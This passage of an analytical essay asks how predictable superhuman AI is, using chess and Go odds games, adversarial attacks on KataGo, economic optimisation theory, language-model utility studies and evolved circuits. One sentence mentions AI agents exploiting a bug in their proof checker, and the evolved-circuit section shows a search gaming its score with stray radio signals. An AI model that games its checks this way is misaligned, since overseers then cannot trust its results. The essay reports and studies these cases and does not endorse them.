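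This argument rests mainly on chess and Go, because programs have nothing left to discover in noughts and crosses. The two games differ in several ways besides richness. Chess players had two decades after Deep Blue to learn from superhuman programs before AlphaZero arrived, whereas Go programs were no better than strong amateurs until shortly before AlphaGo. Go players may therefore have had more to unlearn in 2016, because all of their corrections came at once. A chess master from 1980 might have been as surprised by AlphaZero's games as the commentators in Seoul were by AlphaGo's.

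The two games also lack a common measure of surprise. Sanders's evidence about chess is mainly a list of familiar openings and principles, while the evidence about Go is mainly a list of unfamiliar ones. A better test would be to have experts predict the moves of programs that surpass them by the same margin in perhaps a dozen games, and check whether their predictions were worse in richer games. Until somebody does this, the comparison with Go is a good reason not to assume that a superintelligence will look as familiar as AlphaZero did, but it is much weaker evidence that surprise increases steadily with richness.

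### Playing without a queen

Sanders also argued that AlphaZero is superhuman only when both sides start equal, and predicted that a grandmaster would reliably beat it if it started without its queen. He estimated its rating at about 3,500 and a pawn's value at about 200 rating points, so losing the queen would reduce its effective rating to about 1,500. By the Elo formula, a grandmaster rated 2,500 would then score about 99.7%.

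DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same basic design, and put versions online that start without one or more pieces. The project's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gave an early estimate of about 1,800 for the rating of the version without a queen, in games of moderate length on the website Lichess. Ratings there tend to be higher than official ones, so Sanders's figure was about right for that version.

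Programs like this had trouble because they normally choose moves as if the opponent will reply as well as they would. Against such an opponent, a side without a queen is lost whatever it plays, so the program's search does little to favor the moves most likely to confuse a person. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found that more search could make this worse. Playing without a queen against a fixed opponent, Leela had a win rate of 23% when it searched 100 positions per move, 35% at 800, and 25% at 20,000.

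Joshi changed the search so that the program looked briefly at the opponent's possible replies and then fixed its estimate of how likely each one was. Searching further no longer made it expect better replies, so it kept looking for ways to exploit mistakes. Its win rates at the same three settings became 37%, 58% and 82%.

Other volunteers trained networks specifically for these games. Larry Kaufman explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that they produced training data by having Leela play a piece down in 100,000 to 500,000 games against networks that imitate human players. The resulting network learns which good moves people are likely to miss. Kaufman, the grandmaster whose estimate of a pawn's value Sanders had used, runs these programs on his home computers.

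By December 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a person needed nearly the strength of an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in blitz against Leela without its queen. In blitz, each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. If the break-even rating is about 2,400, a grandmaster rated 2,500 should score only about 64%. Some have done worse. In July 2025, Jaan Ehlvest, a 63-year-old grandmaster who was once fifth in the world, lost three of four three-minute games to Leela and won the other, according to a report by Kaufman that Restrepo quotes in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*.

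Smaller handicaps are harder still for people. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 games in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. Each player had three minutes plus one second per move. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won 20–14, and he lost more than he won on his first day. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, drew a match of bullet chess, which is even faster than blitz, when Leela started without its queen. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura lost 14–2 at blitz when Leela started without a knight, and 9½–4½ when it started without a rook.

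Online results may overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people may stop playing or choose a harder setting once they start winning, and that they may play too fast because Leela does. The tournament in Jerusalem reduced these problems by offering prize money and giving each player 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela, playing at blitz speed without a rook, won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2,166, well below grandmaster level.

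Human players do much better against a handicapped Leela when they have more time. Kaufman estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2,400 would be an even match for Leela playing without a rook, and that a queen is worth about twice as much as a rook at the start of the game. A grandmaster with an extra queen and plenty of time should therefore still win easily. Kaufman, aged 78, generally loses to the queenless version at blitz but beats it at slower speeds.

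Sanders was probably right about AlphaZero as it existed, and about slow games. He was wrong to treat a missing queen as a fixed number of rating points, because the size of the handicap depends on how much time the human has and on whether the program has learned what people overlook. The improvement also matters for the argument about richness, because chess was no richer in 2025 than in 2017, but different training and search let a program do something that Sanders's calculation had ruled out.

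In 2026 the top Go professional Shin Jin-seo beat the program KataGo 2–1 with a head start of only two stones. Some observers had overestimated KataGo, thinking it much too strong to lose a match with that handicap.

### Weaknesses that amateurs can exploit

Even without a handicap, KataGo can lose to an opponent that most club players would beat. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It loses to human amateurs, but it won 97% of its games against KataGo.

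The adversary usually wins by what Wang and colleagues call a cyclic attack. It lets KataGo's stones form a ring around one of its own groups, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. One of Wang's colleagues, a strong amateur, learned to do this without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

In the forum post *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, lightvector, recalls that when the problem with ring-shaped groups first came up, in about 2020 or 2021, he tested other Go programs and found that they shared it. This gave him some warning that the programs misjudged certain positions, but not that a weak opponent could steer them into those positions in almost every game.

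No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. Amateurs beat the adversary and KataGo beats amateurs, so KataGo's rating should be far above the adversary's, yet the adversary beats KataGo. Ratings predict results against the kinds of opponent a program has already played, and KataGo had not played one like this adversary.

The weakness has been hard to fix, even though people can explain the defence to a beginner. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions with these rings, and KataGo learned to defeat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against the improved versions. One of them beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move, about a thousand times as many as it needs to play at a superhuman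 level.

Another adversary, which did not use rings, beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games when KataGo searched only 512 positions per move. It got KataGo to give away two stones where KataGo would then need to capture one back. The recapture was illegal because Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survived. KataGo fell for this even though it had trained under the rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

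Tseng and colleagues also had KataGo and an adversary take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat every earlier adversary, but the last adversary still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The training had made attacks harder but not impossible. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

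Experts also guessed wrong about the cause of this weakness. KataGo's developer suggested that its convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, might have learned a local rule for judging groups that failed on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a strong Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. An adapted adversary beat it in 78% of games with the same kind of attack. A reader who had also suspected convolutions conceded, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, that he seemed to have been wrong. KataGo added support for transformers in 2026, which should make it stronger, but this experiment gives little reason to expect that the change alone will remove the weakness.

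After several rounds of this, an observer could have predicted with some confidence that more training would produce another winning attack, and guessed that it would probably involve a ring, because most of the reliable attacks did. Probably nobody could have predicted that an attack would involve giving away two stones.

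## Economics: predicting behaviour by assuming people optimise

Economists often predict what people will do without modelling how those people think. They assume that a person or firm pursues some goal well, work out which action would best serve that goal, and predict that action.

The economist Milton Friedman defended this method in 1953 with the example of an expert billiard player. An observer can predict the player's shots very well by assuming that he knows the equations of motion, judges every angle exactly by eye and instantly calculates where to aim. The player does none of this, but he wouldn't be an expert unless his shots came out much as if he had. Friedman argued that, similarly, few managers calculate the price that would maximise their profit, but a firm whose habits keep it far from that price tends to lose money and may eventually close.

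The observer can predict the billiard player's shot because they know enough physics to work out which shots succeed. Deep Blue's programmers could not do the same for chess, so they could not predict its moves. Assuming that somebody optimises therefore gives a location prediction only when the observer can solve the problem too. When the solver is much stronger than the observer, the observer faces Vingean uncertainty and has to rely on outcome predictions.

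Friedman also thought that economists had to learn from experience where the assumption works. For example, the formula for an object falling in a vacuum is accurate for a compact ball dropped from a roof but very inaccurate for a feather, although the air pressure is the same for both. People have to drop things to find out how much the air matters. Economists have had a long time to test their assumption on people and firms, but very little time to test it on AI systems.

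### Expected utility

Most choices have uncertain results, so economists need a rule for comparing gambles. Expected utility theory gives each possible result x a number u(x), its utility, which measures how much the person wants it. The expected utility of an option is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The person chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose Ann's utility for a sum of money is the square root of the number of pounds, and she can take £400 or toss a coin for £1,000. The £400 has a utility of 20. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × √1,000, or about 15.8, so she takes the £400 even though the toss is worth £500 on average. The same function implies that she would prefer any certain sum above £250 to the toss. An economist who has worked out her utility function from a few choices can therefore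 predict many of her other choices.

Ann doesn't have to do these sums. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that people choose as if they were maximising expected utility whenever their preferences meet certain conditions. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which uses the conditions to test AI models, lists four:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
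- Continuity: a tiny change in the probabilities does not reverse a firm preference.
- Independence: anything two gambles have in common makes no difference to which one they prefer.

The theory implies that people will look for ways round a rule that stops them making money. Suppose a city caps the rent on a flat at £1,200 a month when tenants would pay £1,500. The cap costs the landlord £3,600 a year. He could recover the money by charging separately for furniture, but he would have to spend £200 on paperwork and risk a 10% chance of a £5,000 fine. If his utility is roughly proportional to money for sums of this size, he compares the £3,600 with an expected cost of £200 + 0.1 × £5,000 = £700, and charges for the furniture. A £50,000 fine would raise the expected cost to £5,200, and he would have to look for a safer way to recover the money.

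An official can predict that landlords will look for loopholes without knowing which ones they will find. In 1696, England began to tax houses by their number of windows, and owners responded by bricking windows up. The AI agents that exploited a bug in their proof checker found the same kind of loophole.

### Efficient markets

The stock market is the clearest case in economics of predicting results confidently without knowing the details. According to the efficient market hypothesis, share prices already reflect the information available to traders. Suppose public news showed that a share selling for £100 today would sell for £110 tomorrow. Traders would immediately buy it until the price was close to £110, so the predictable rise would disappear. An economist who knows nothing about the company can therefore predict that its public news offers no easy profit. But because the price already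 reflects the available information, its next change will mostly depend on news that has not arrived yet, so the economist can't predict it.

The efficient-market hypothesis is roughly right. Most professional fund managers do worse over ten years, after fees, than an index of the whole market. But it can't be exactly right. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices reflected all information, nobody would earn anything by gathering it. A few traders have also beaten the market for decades, most famously the mathematicians at the Medallion fund, who searched old prices for patterns others had missed.

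A market's efficiency depends on who trades in it. A market that offers no easy profits to today's traders might still offer some to a much stronger trader, just as AlphaZero found good moves that grandmasters had missed in centuries of study. If many such traders competed, they would soon use up the new opportunities too. An economist could then again predict that no easy profits were left, but would have even less idea of how the traders had removed them.

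### The record of economic forecasts

Economists are much worse at predicting recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 with actual growth. Output fell in 153 of the 1,306 country-years examined. In April of the year before, the average private-sector forecast was for a fall in only 5 of those 153 cases, and there were 8 false alarms. Forecasters were right in 1,150 country-years, three fewer than if they had predicted growth every time. Even in October of the recession year, the average forecast was for a fall in only 118 of the 153 cases. Forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were almost identical. BNN Bloomberg (2019) cites the economist Andrew Brigden's finding that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

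These figures probably make forecasters look worse informed than they were. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance of recession will usually still predict growth, because they have to give a single number. An and colleagues found that forecasts for recession years began to drop below the usual level around the middle of the year before, though not nearly far enough. Governments might also prevent some recessions that economists foresee, but if this happened often, there would have been many more than 8 false alarms. Forecasters similarly missed booms, which An and colleagues take as some evidence that forecasters lacked information and were not just afraid to announce bad news.

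Assuming that people optimise doesn't help much with this problem. An economist may be able to use the assumption to predict how households will respond if a large bank fails, but not to predict that the bank is about to fail.

Economists do better when they know the situation and only have to predict how people will respond. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, paid nearly 10,000 online workers a dollar each to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. They tried 18 ways of motivating the workers, including bonuses, donations to charity and comparisons with other workers. They showed 208 academic experts the results of three of these and asked them to predict the average score for each of the other 15. The experts' average forecasts correlated at 0.77 with the real scores, were typically wrong by about 5%, and were more accurate than 96% of the individual experts.

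Economic theory may not account for much of this. Professors with more citations did no better than other experts. Students and online workers predicted the scores less accurately than the experts did, but ranked the 15 treatments just as well. Even workers who received no bonus averaged more than 1,000 points, whereas someone who cared only about money would have taken the dollar and pressed nothing. Predicting those scores requires knowing what else people care about. Anyone who has done a dull job has some idea of that, but forecasters have no comparable experience of being an AI.

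### Choices that break the theory

In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that expected utility theory cannot explain. In the usual version, the first is between A and B, and the second between C and D:

- A: $1 million for certain.
- B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
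- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. Let the utility of getting nothing be zero. Choosing A over B then means that u($1m) is greater than 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m), so 0.11u($1m) is greater than 0.10u($5m). Choosing D over C means the opposite, that 0.10u($5m) is greater than 0.11u($1m). This contradiction arises whatever the utility function is, as *Dynamic probabilistic decision networks* (2026) stresses.

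Economists usually conclude that people violate independence, because the two choices differ only in that A and B share an 89% chance of $1 million, while C and D share an 89% chance of nothing. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) notes that a large replication confirmed the pattern. It also notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi explained the pattern without giving up independence, by dropping the assumption that people can always compare two options. A third explanation is regret, since someone who turned down a certain $1 million and won nothing would feel terrible. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that the choices become consistent if utility can also depend on what the person would have received from the other option.

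These repairs make the theory less predictive. If an economist can add regret to the utility function whenever a choice looks inconsistent, the theory rules out fewer choices.

### The Lucas critique and AI agents

A forecaster can measure how people have behaved and assume they will continue, instead of working out their behaviour from their goals. Robert Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) why that assumption can fail when a government changes its policy.

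Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve. In past data, unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, so some economists inferred that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas described a seller who sees the price of her own goods rise but can't immediately tell whether demand for them has grown or all prices are rising. She produces a little more in case demand has grown. When prices rise unexpectedly, many sellers do this and output grows. But if the government keeps inflation high, sellers learn to expect it and stop responding. The measured relation was real, but it depended on expectations that the new policy would change.

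The resulting errors can be large. Lucas calculated that an investment tax credit would have about seven times as much effect if firms expected it to end soon as if they expected it to be permanent, because they would hurry to invest while it lasted. Under more realistic assumptions about how often governments offer such credits, the ratio was about four and a half.

Lucas was writing about how the same people respond to a new policy, but his argument extends to AI systems taking over people's decisions. Suppose a city has found that a £5,000 fine keeps most landlords within its rent cap, mainly because they don't know the housing code well enough to find a loophole. If the landlords hand over their lettings to AI agents that can read the entire code in a minute, the city's past compliance figures will no longer be a good guide to how well the fine works. Lucas also observed that old relationships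 often hold for a while because people adapt slowly. AI agents might adapt much faster, and an update to one widely used model could change millions of decisions on the same day.

Different models also make different choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 language models choose between investment portfolios with stated average returns and levels of risk. All 12 were averse to risk, but the most cautious was almost four times as averse as the least. Buchanan and Foster were also able to retrain a model to have a chosen level of risk aversion. If most savers switched from one company's model to another's, a relation between interest rates and saving measured before the switch might therefore no longer hold.

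Lucas's remedy was to work out people's behaviour from their goals and expectations, and estimate how it would change with the policy. He thought outsiders could do this only if they shared those people's view of what was likely to happen. A forecaster may not share the expectations of a machine that knows much more. The remedy also requires the machine to have goals stable enough to reason from.

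### The exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky

In a 2021 online discussion, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether expected utility is a good theory of advanced AI. Ngo, an AI researcher, asked how much economics' successful predictions support the theory.

Yudkowsky replied that the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence, because brains that evolved for life on the savannah got people to the moon. Ngo said that he was asking for successful predictions. Yudkowsky answered that the theory had few famous ones because people already regarded most of its implications as common sense. One of his examples was that people will look for a way round a regulation that stops them from making money. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy sex. This is a real implication even if everybody knew it already, since organisms could have turned out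 to enjoy rolling down hills instead.

Ngo accepted that most of a theory's predictions will be familiar. But the theory of evolution has also produced new ones, and he thought expected utility theory should too if it was as deep as Yudkowsky believed. He argued that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they have already seen, and that testing new predictions is almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky replied that there were only two major examples of general optimisers, natural selection and humans, and people had already seen what both could do. He would rather reason from them, though with less confidence than he would have in thermodynamics, than give up. Ngo thought that having only two examples made it worse that nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about them.

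Apollo is good evidence that a mind can succeed in a domain very different from the one that shaped it, which is a reason to doubt that an AI's abilities will stay within the domains of its training. But Apollo is weak evidence for expected utility in particular. The rocket would still have reached the moon if every engineer at NASA had made Allais's choices, which violate expected utility. Its success fits any theory in which people plan towards goals and correct their mistakes.

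Ngo was right to ask for predictions that could fail, and Allais had already tested one. Strict expected utility theory rules out choosing both A and D, but many people do. In the exchange, Yudkowsky was defending a looser claim, that people want some things more than others, think some things more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose. Allais's results don't refute this looser claim, but it supports fewer conclusions. We can use it to predict that a landlord will look for a loophole, but not to predict what an AI will want, or that it will want the same thing in every situation.

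A reader of the exchange proposed a new prediction about bacteria. If a bacterium can turn chemical A into chemical B and B back into A, losing energy each time, it should not run both reactions at once. More generally, biologists should be able to assign every chemical in the cell a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. If they found an exception, the reader would first look for an unnoticed purpose. If there was none, the reader would count the exception heavily against the theory.

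Yudkowsky also predicted that an AI trained until it could solve many new kinds of problem would tend to give weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and roughly multiply the two weights when dividing limited resources between competing plans. Language models now solve many new problems, so researchers can test something close to this prediction.

### Whether language models' choices fit a utility function

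*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for Yudkowsky's prediction. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of events drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. A model that chose by tossing a coin would produce a cycle (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in a quarter of sets of three events. The largest models did so in less than 1%. The models also chose between gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100. The more capable a model was, the closer the utility fitted to its choices for a gamble came to the probability-weighted average of its utilities for the possible results, as expected utility theory requires. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

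Other experiments found more inconsistency. The models Buchanan and Foster tested respected clear improvements in risk and return and seldom had circular preferences. But adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two, which should not happen. On a scale where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested models on 12 sets of moral dilemmas that varied in seriousness and order of presentation. No model's choices fitted a consistent ranking in all 12 sets. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that the wording of a scenario also affects how much risk language models will take, much as it does with people.

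*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results like these depend too much on the prompt, the model and the subject to show that a language model has a stable utility function. That conclusion is fair for the models tested so far, but most of them were well behind the strongest models of late 2026. If the trend Mazeika and colleagues found has continued, newer models should be more consistent.

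Consistent answers are of limited use to a forecaster unless they predict what a model does in other situations. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. The utilities they fitted to some of a model's choices correctly predicted 94.4% of its other choices. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which was one it had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

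Entries written after a direct appeal for special effort beat ordinary ones 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work. They may not have believed in the sponsor. But when the prompt promised money for something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor, so the promise did sometimes affect their work. This could be because developers train models to avoid helping with harmful things, not because the models weighed outcomes. On this evidence, a forecaster who has measured a model's utilities can predict its answers to similar questions very well, but not how hard it will work for the outcomes it chose.

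## Physics: what known laws rule out and what they leave open

A forecaster who doesn't know a machine's goals can still predict that it will obey the laws of physics. Physicists use those laws to predict what no device can do, what exists but hasn't been observed yet, and which designs or materials will work. Their predictions have been most reliable about what no device can do and least reliable about designs and materials, where they often know the laws but can't work out what follows from them.

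### The Carnot limit

A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and gives off the rest to something colder. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that the share it can turn into work has a ceiling set only by the two temperatures. In its modern form the ceiling is

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot,

with both temperatures in kelvin, which count up from absolute zero. Take a power station that heats steam to 600°C (873 K) and cools it with river water at 20°C (293 K). Its ceiling is 1 − 293/873, or about 66.4%. Of every 1,000 joules of heat it takes from the steam, it can turn at most 664 into work. Real steam plants of this kind manage a little under half.

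Suppose someone claims that a superintelligence has designed an engine that uses the same steam and the same river but turns 800 of every 1,000 joules of heat into work, passing the other 200 to the river. An ideal engine run backwards is a heat pump, which uses 664 joules of work to take 336 joules of heat from the river and deliver 1,000 to the steam. If the new engine drives this heat pump, the steam gets back all the heat it lost. The river gains 200 joules and loses 336, and 136 joules of work are left over. Together the machines would turn heat from a cool river into work and change nothing else. The second law of thermodynamics forbids this, and nobody has found an exception to it.

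The argument doesn't depend on pistons, turbines or any other part of the engine, so it covers engines nobody has thought of yet. Unlike the limits from complexity theory, this limit rules out something people would pay a great deal for.

The 66.4% limit assumes that the engine runs between those two temperatures, which a designer can change. Modern gas-fired power stations burn their fuel at about 1,600°C, which raises the limit to 84%, and the best turn about 64% of the fuel's energy into electricity. Carnot's limit doesn't apply to a fuel cell, because a fuel cell doesn't turn its fuel into heat first. A forecaster would therefore be wrong to treat 66.4% as a limit on all power stations.

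William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, made a more instructive mistake in 1862, when he estimated the age of the Sun. He knew that the Sun could not shine without using up energy, and the only large enough source he knew of was gravity, which would have released heat as matter fell together to form the Sun. He concluded that the Sun had almost certainly not lit the Earth for 500 million years. The Sun is actually about 4.6 billion years old. It runs on nuclear fusion, which was unknown at the time. The conservation of energy held, but unlike Carnot's argument, which needs no list of engines, Kelvin's needed a complete list of energy sources. His was incomplete, as he had admitted it might be.

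In addition to his argument from chess, Sanders argues that a superintelligence would have to get its energy from the Sun, the Earth or the Moon, much as people do. Kelvin made the same type of prediction, but physicists now have a much better list of energy sources.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers in the 1840s knew that Uranus was drifting from the path implied by Newton's law of gravity. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and used the drift to calculate where that planet must be. He sent the position to Johann Galle at the Berlin observatory. On 23 September 1846, the day the letter arrived, Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position, about twice the width of the full Moon.

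Le Verrier predicted Neptune's location very precisely, even though some of his model was wrong. He had started from a numerical pattern in the planets' distances that Neptune doesn't follow. He put its orbit about 20% too far out and made the planet about twice as heavy as it is, but the two errors largely cancelled during the decades when Neptune was affecting Uranus most.

In 1859 Le Verrier used the same method on Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slowly, and the pull of the other planets explained all but 38 arcseconds (about 0.01 degrees) of this movement per century. He proposed that an unseen planet, or a ring of small bodies, orbited even closer to the Sun. A country doctor with a telescope then reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier questioned him and believed him, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Astronomers looked for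 it during eclipses for the next fifty years. Several reported sightings, but nobody could confirm one.

There is no Vulcan. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, adds a small movement on every orbit:

extra angle per orbit = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)).

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is the planet's average distance from the Sun, and e measures how elongated its orbit is. For Mercury, the formula gives about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits per century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century. By then, better measurements had raised the unexplained movement to 43 arcseconds as well.

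A careful forecaster in 1859 probably could not have known that the prediction of Vulcan would fail when the prediction of Neptune had succeeded. Both came from the same astronomer, using the same law and method. One warning sign was that Mercury is closer to the Sun than any other planet, so its orbit tested Newton's law where gravity was strongest. But Uranus had been the most distant planet known before Neptune, and George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, had suspected that the law might fail at such distances. A forecaster who distrusted the law under extreme conditions would have been right about Vulcan but wrong about Neptune, and astronomers could settle either case only by observation.

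### Two families of superconductors

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. By 1973 the highest such temperature known was 23 K, or −250°C, and many physicists doubted that anyone would get far beyond 30 K. The physicist Bernd Matthias had discovered hundreds of superconductors and had rules of thumb for finding more. He favoured metals with cubic crystals and told people to avoid oxygen, magnetism and insulators.

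In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at about 30 K in an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. Within a year, other researchers had reached 93 K with a related material. These materials go against three of Matthias's rules, because they contain oxygen and chemists make them by slightly altering magnetic insulators. Bednorz and Müller had a theoretical reason to expect strong effects in certain oxides and had been testing them for about three years. Physicists still have no agreed explanation of superconductivity in copper oxides, so it is unclear whether that reason is why the materials work.

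The idea of hydrogen-rich superconductors, by contrast, came from theory. In ordinary superconductors, vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, and physicists have had a good theory of this since 1957. Neil Ashcroft used it in 1968 to argue that hydrogen squeezed hard enough to become a metal should superconduct at a high temperature, because its light atoms vibrate fast. In 2004 he suggested using compounds with a lot of hydrogen, in which the other atoms would help compress the hydrogen.

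By then, computers were becoming fast enough to test particular compounds. A program tries many arrangements of the atoms and picks the one with the lowest energy at a given pressure. Physicists then calculate how strongly the vibrations of that arrangement would bind the electrons. In 2017 Hanyu Liu and colleagues used this method to predict that a compound with ten hydrogen atoms for each atom of lanthanum would superconduct at about 280 K, close to room temperature, under about two million atmospheres. Experimenters made the compound, and in 2019 they reported superconductivity at about 250 K under 1.7 million atmospheres.

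Theorists have published many predictions of this kind, and experimenters have tested only some of them, so the successes don't show how often such predictions are right. Still, physicists could predict the hydrogen-rich materials, unlike the copper oxides, because they understood the mechanism and the calculation was feasible.

Researchers also need to think of calculating a material's properties. Magnesium diboride is a simple compound that chemists had known since the 1950s and could easily buy. It superconducts at 39 K by the ordinary mechanism, but nobody noticed until 2001, when a Japanese group cooled some and measured it.

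### Circuits evolved on real hardware

A computer can do much of this searching. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, makes random changes to a set of candidate designs, scores the results, keeps mostly the better ones and repeats. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used one to design a circuit that distinguished a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000.

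His chip was a grid of small cells, and software could change what each cell did and which neighbours it connected to. He let the algorithm use 100 of them. Their settings took up 1,800 bits, which allows 2^1800, or about 10^542, different circuits. The algorithm tested 50 candidates per generation for 5,000 generations, running each on the real chip for five seconds. That made about 250,000 tests, a negligible fraction of the possible circuits.

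Many people thought the task was impossible. An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock or other parts that measure time, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds. The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant five volts. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit separated the tones perfectly.

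Only 32 of the cells mattered to the result. Thompson thought a human designer would have needed a much larger area of the chip, though he conceded that a genius might prove him wrong, and nobody tested this. A few of the 32 cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed one of them at a constant value.

Engineers design such chips as if every cell were a logic gate that is either on or off. A gate is really a group of transistors whose voltage passes through every value in between, and it can disturb its neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. Engineers follow design rules that make these effects too small to matter. The algorithm had no such rules and kept whatever raised the score.

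Engineers later understood the circuit only in part. They simulated it and rebuilt it from separate components, but neither version worked. They found that the original circuit was completely inactive during each pulse of the tone, yet responded correctly to the pulse's length within 200 nanoseconds of its end. They could explain how most of the circuit turned a small difference in its starting state into a clean output, but not what caused the difference. Their best guess was that stray electric charge built up or leaked away during the pulse.

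In *The Evolved Radio*, Bird and Layzell describe a similar search that went wrong. The algorithm's task was to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, with a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second. It could connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor, but the board had none. Because ten transistors almost never oscillate by chance, Bird and Layzell also gave points for any strong output, even noise, to get the search started.

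Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, with the metal tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial. The waves stayed steady for the two milliseconds that each test lasted. These circuits were useless as oscillators because they depended on an outside signal.

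Bird and Layzell could explain the radio better than the circuits that did oscillate. Replacing the transistors in one oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%, and simulated copies did not oscillate. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, so a conventional oscillator would have been a far better product.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising solutions found by AI, notes that the radio could only have appeared in a physical device, because a simplified simulation would not have included the other computers. An observer could have predicted that the algorithm would find high-scoring circuits, but could not have predicted what those circuits did without thinking of the laboratory's radio waves.

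These experiments also bear on strong uncontainability. The 10th-century reader of the air conditioner's blueprint did not know the relevant laws of nature. An engineer in 1997 did, but would still have expected Thompson's circuit to fail, even with all 1,800 bits to study, because the engineer's working model left out the effects the circuit used. The algorithm had no information about electricity, but it could find the circuit because it tested candidates on the real chip. People can therefore encounter solutions they would not expect to work even when the solver has no new physics and little or no intelligence.

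### An antenna and a detector designed in simulation

Most automated design happens in simulation, where a search can use only effects that somebody has programmed in. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved antennas in simulation for three small NASA satellites. Each antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres wide and high. The algorithm varied a list of building instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" or "turn by this angle", and a program calculated how well the resulting antenna would send and receive.

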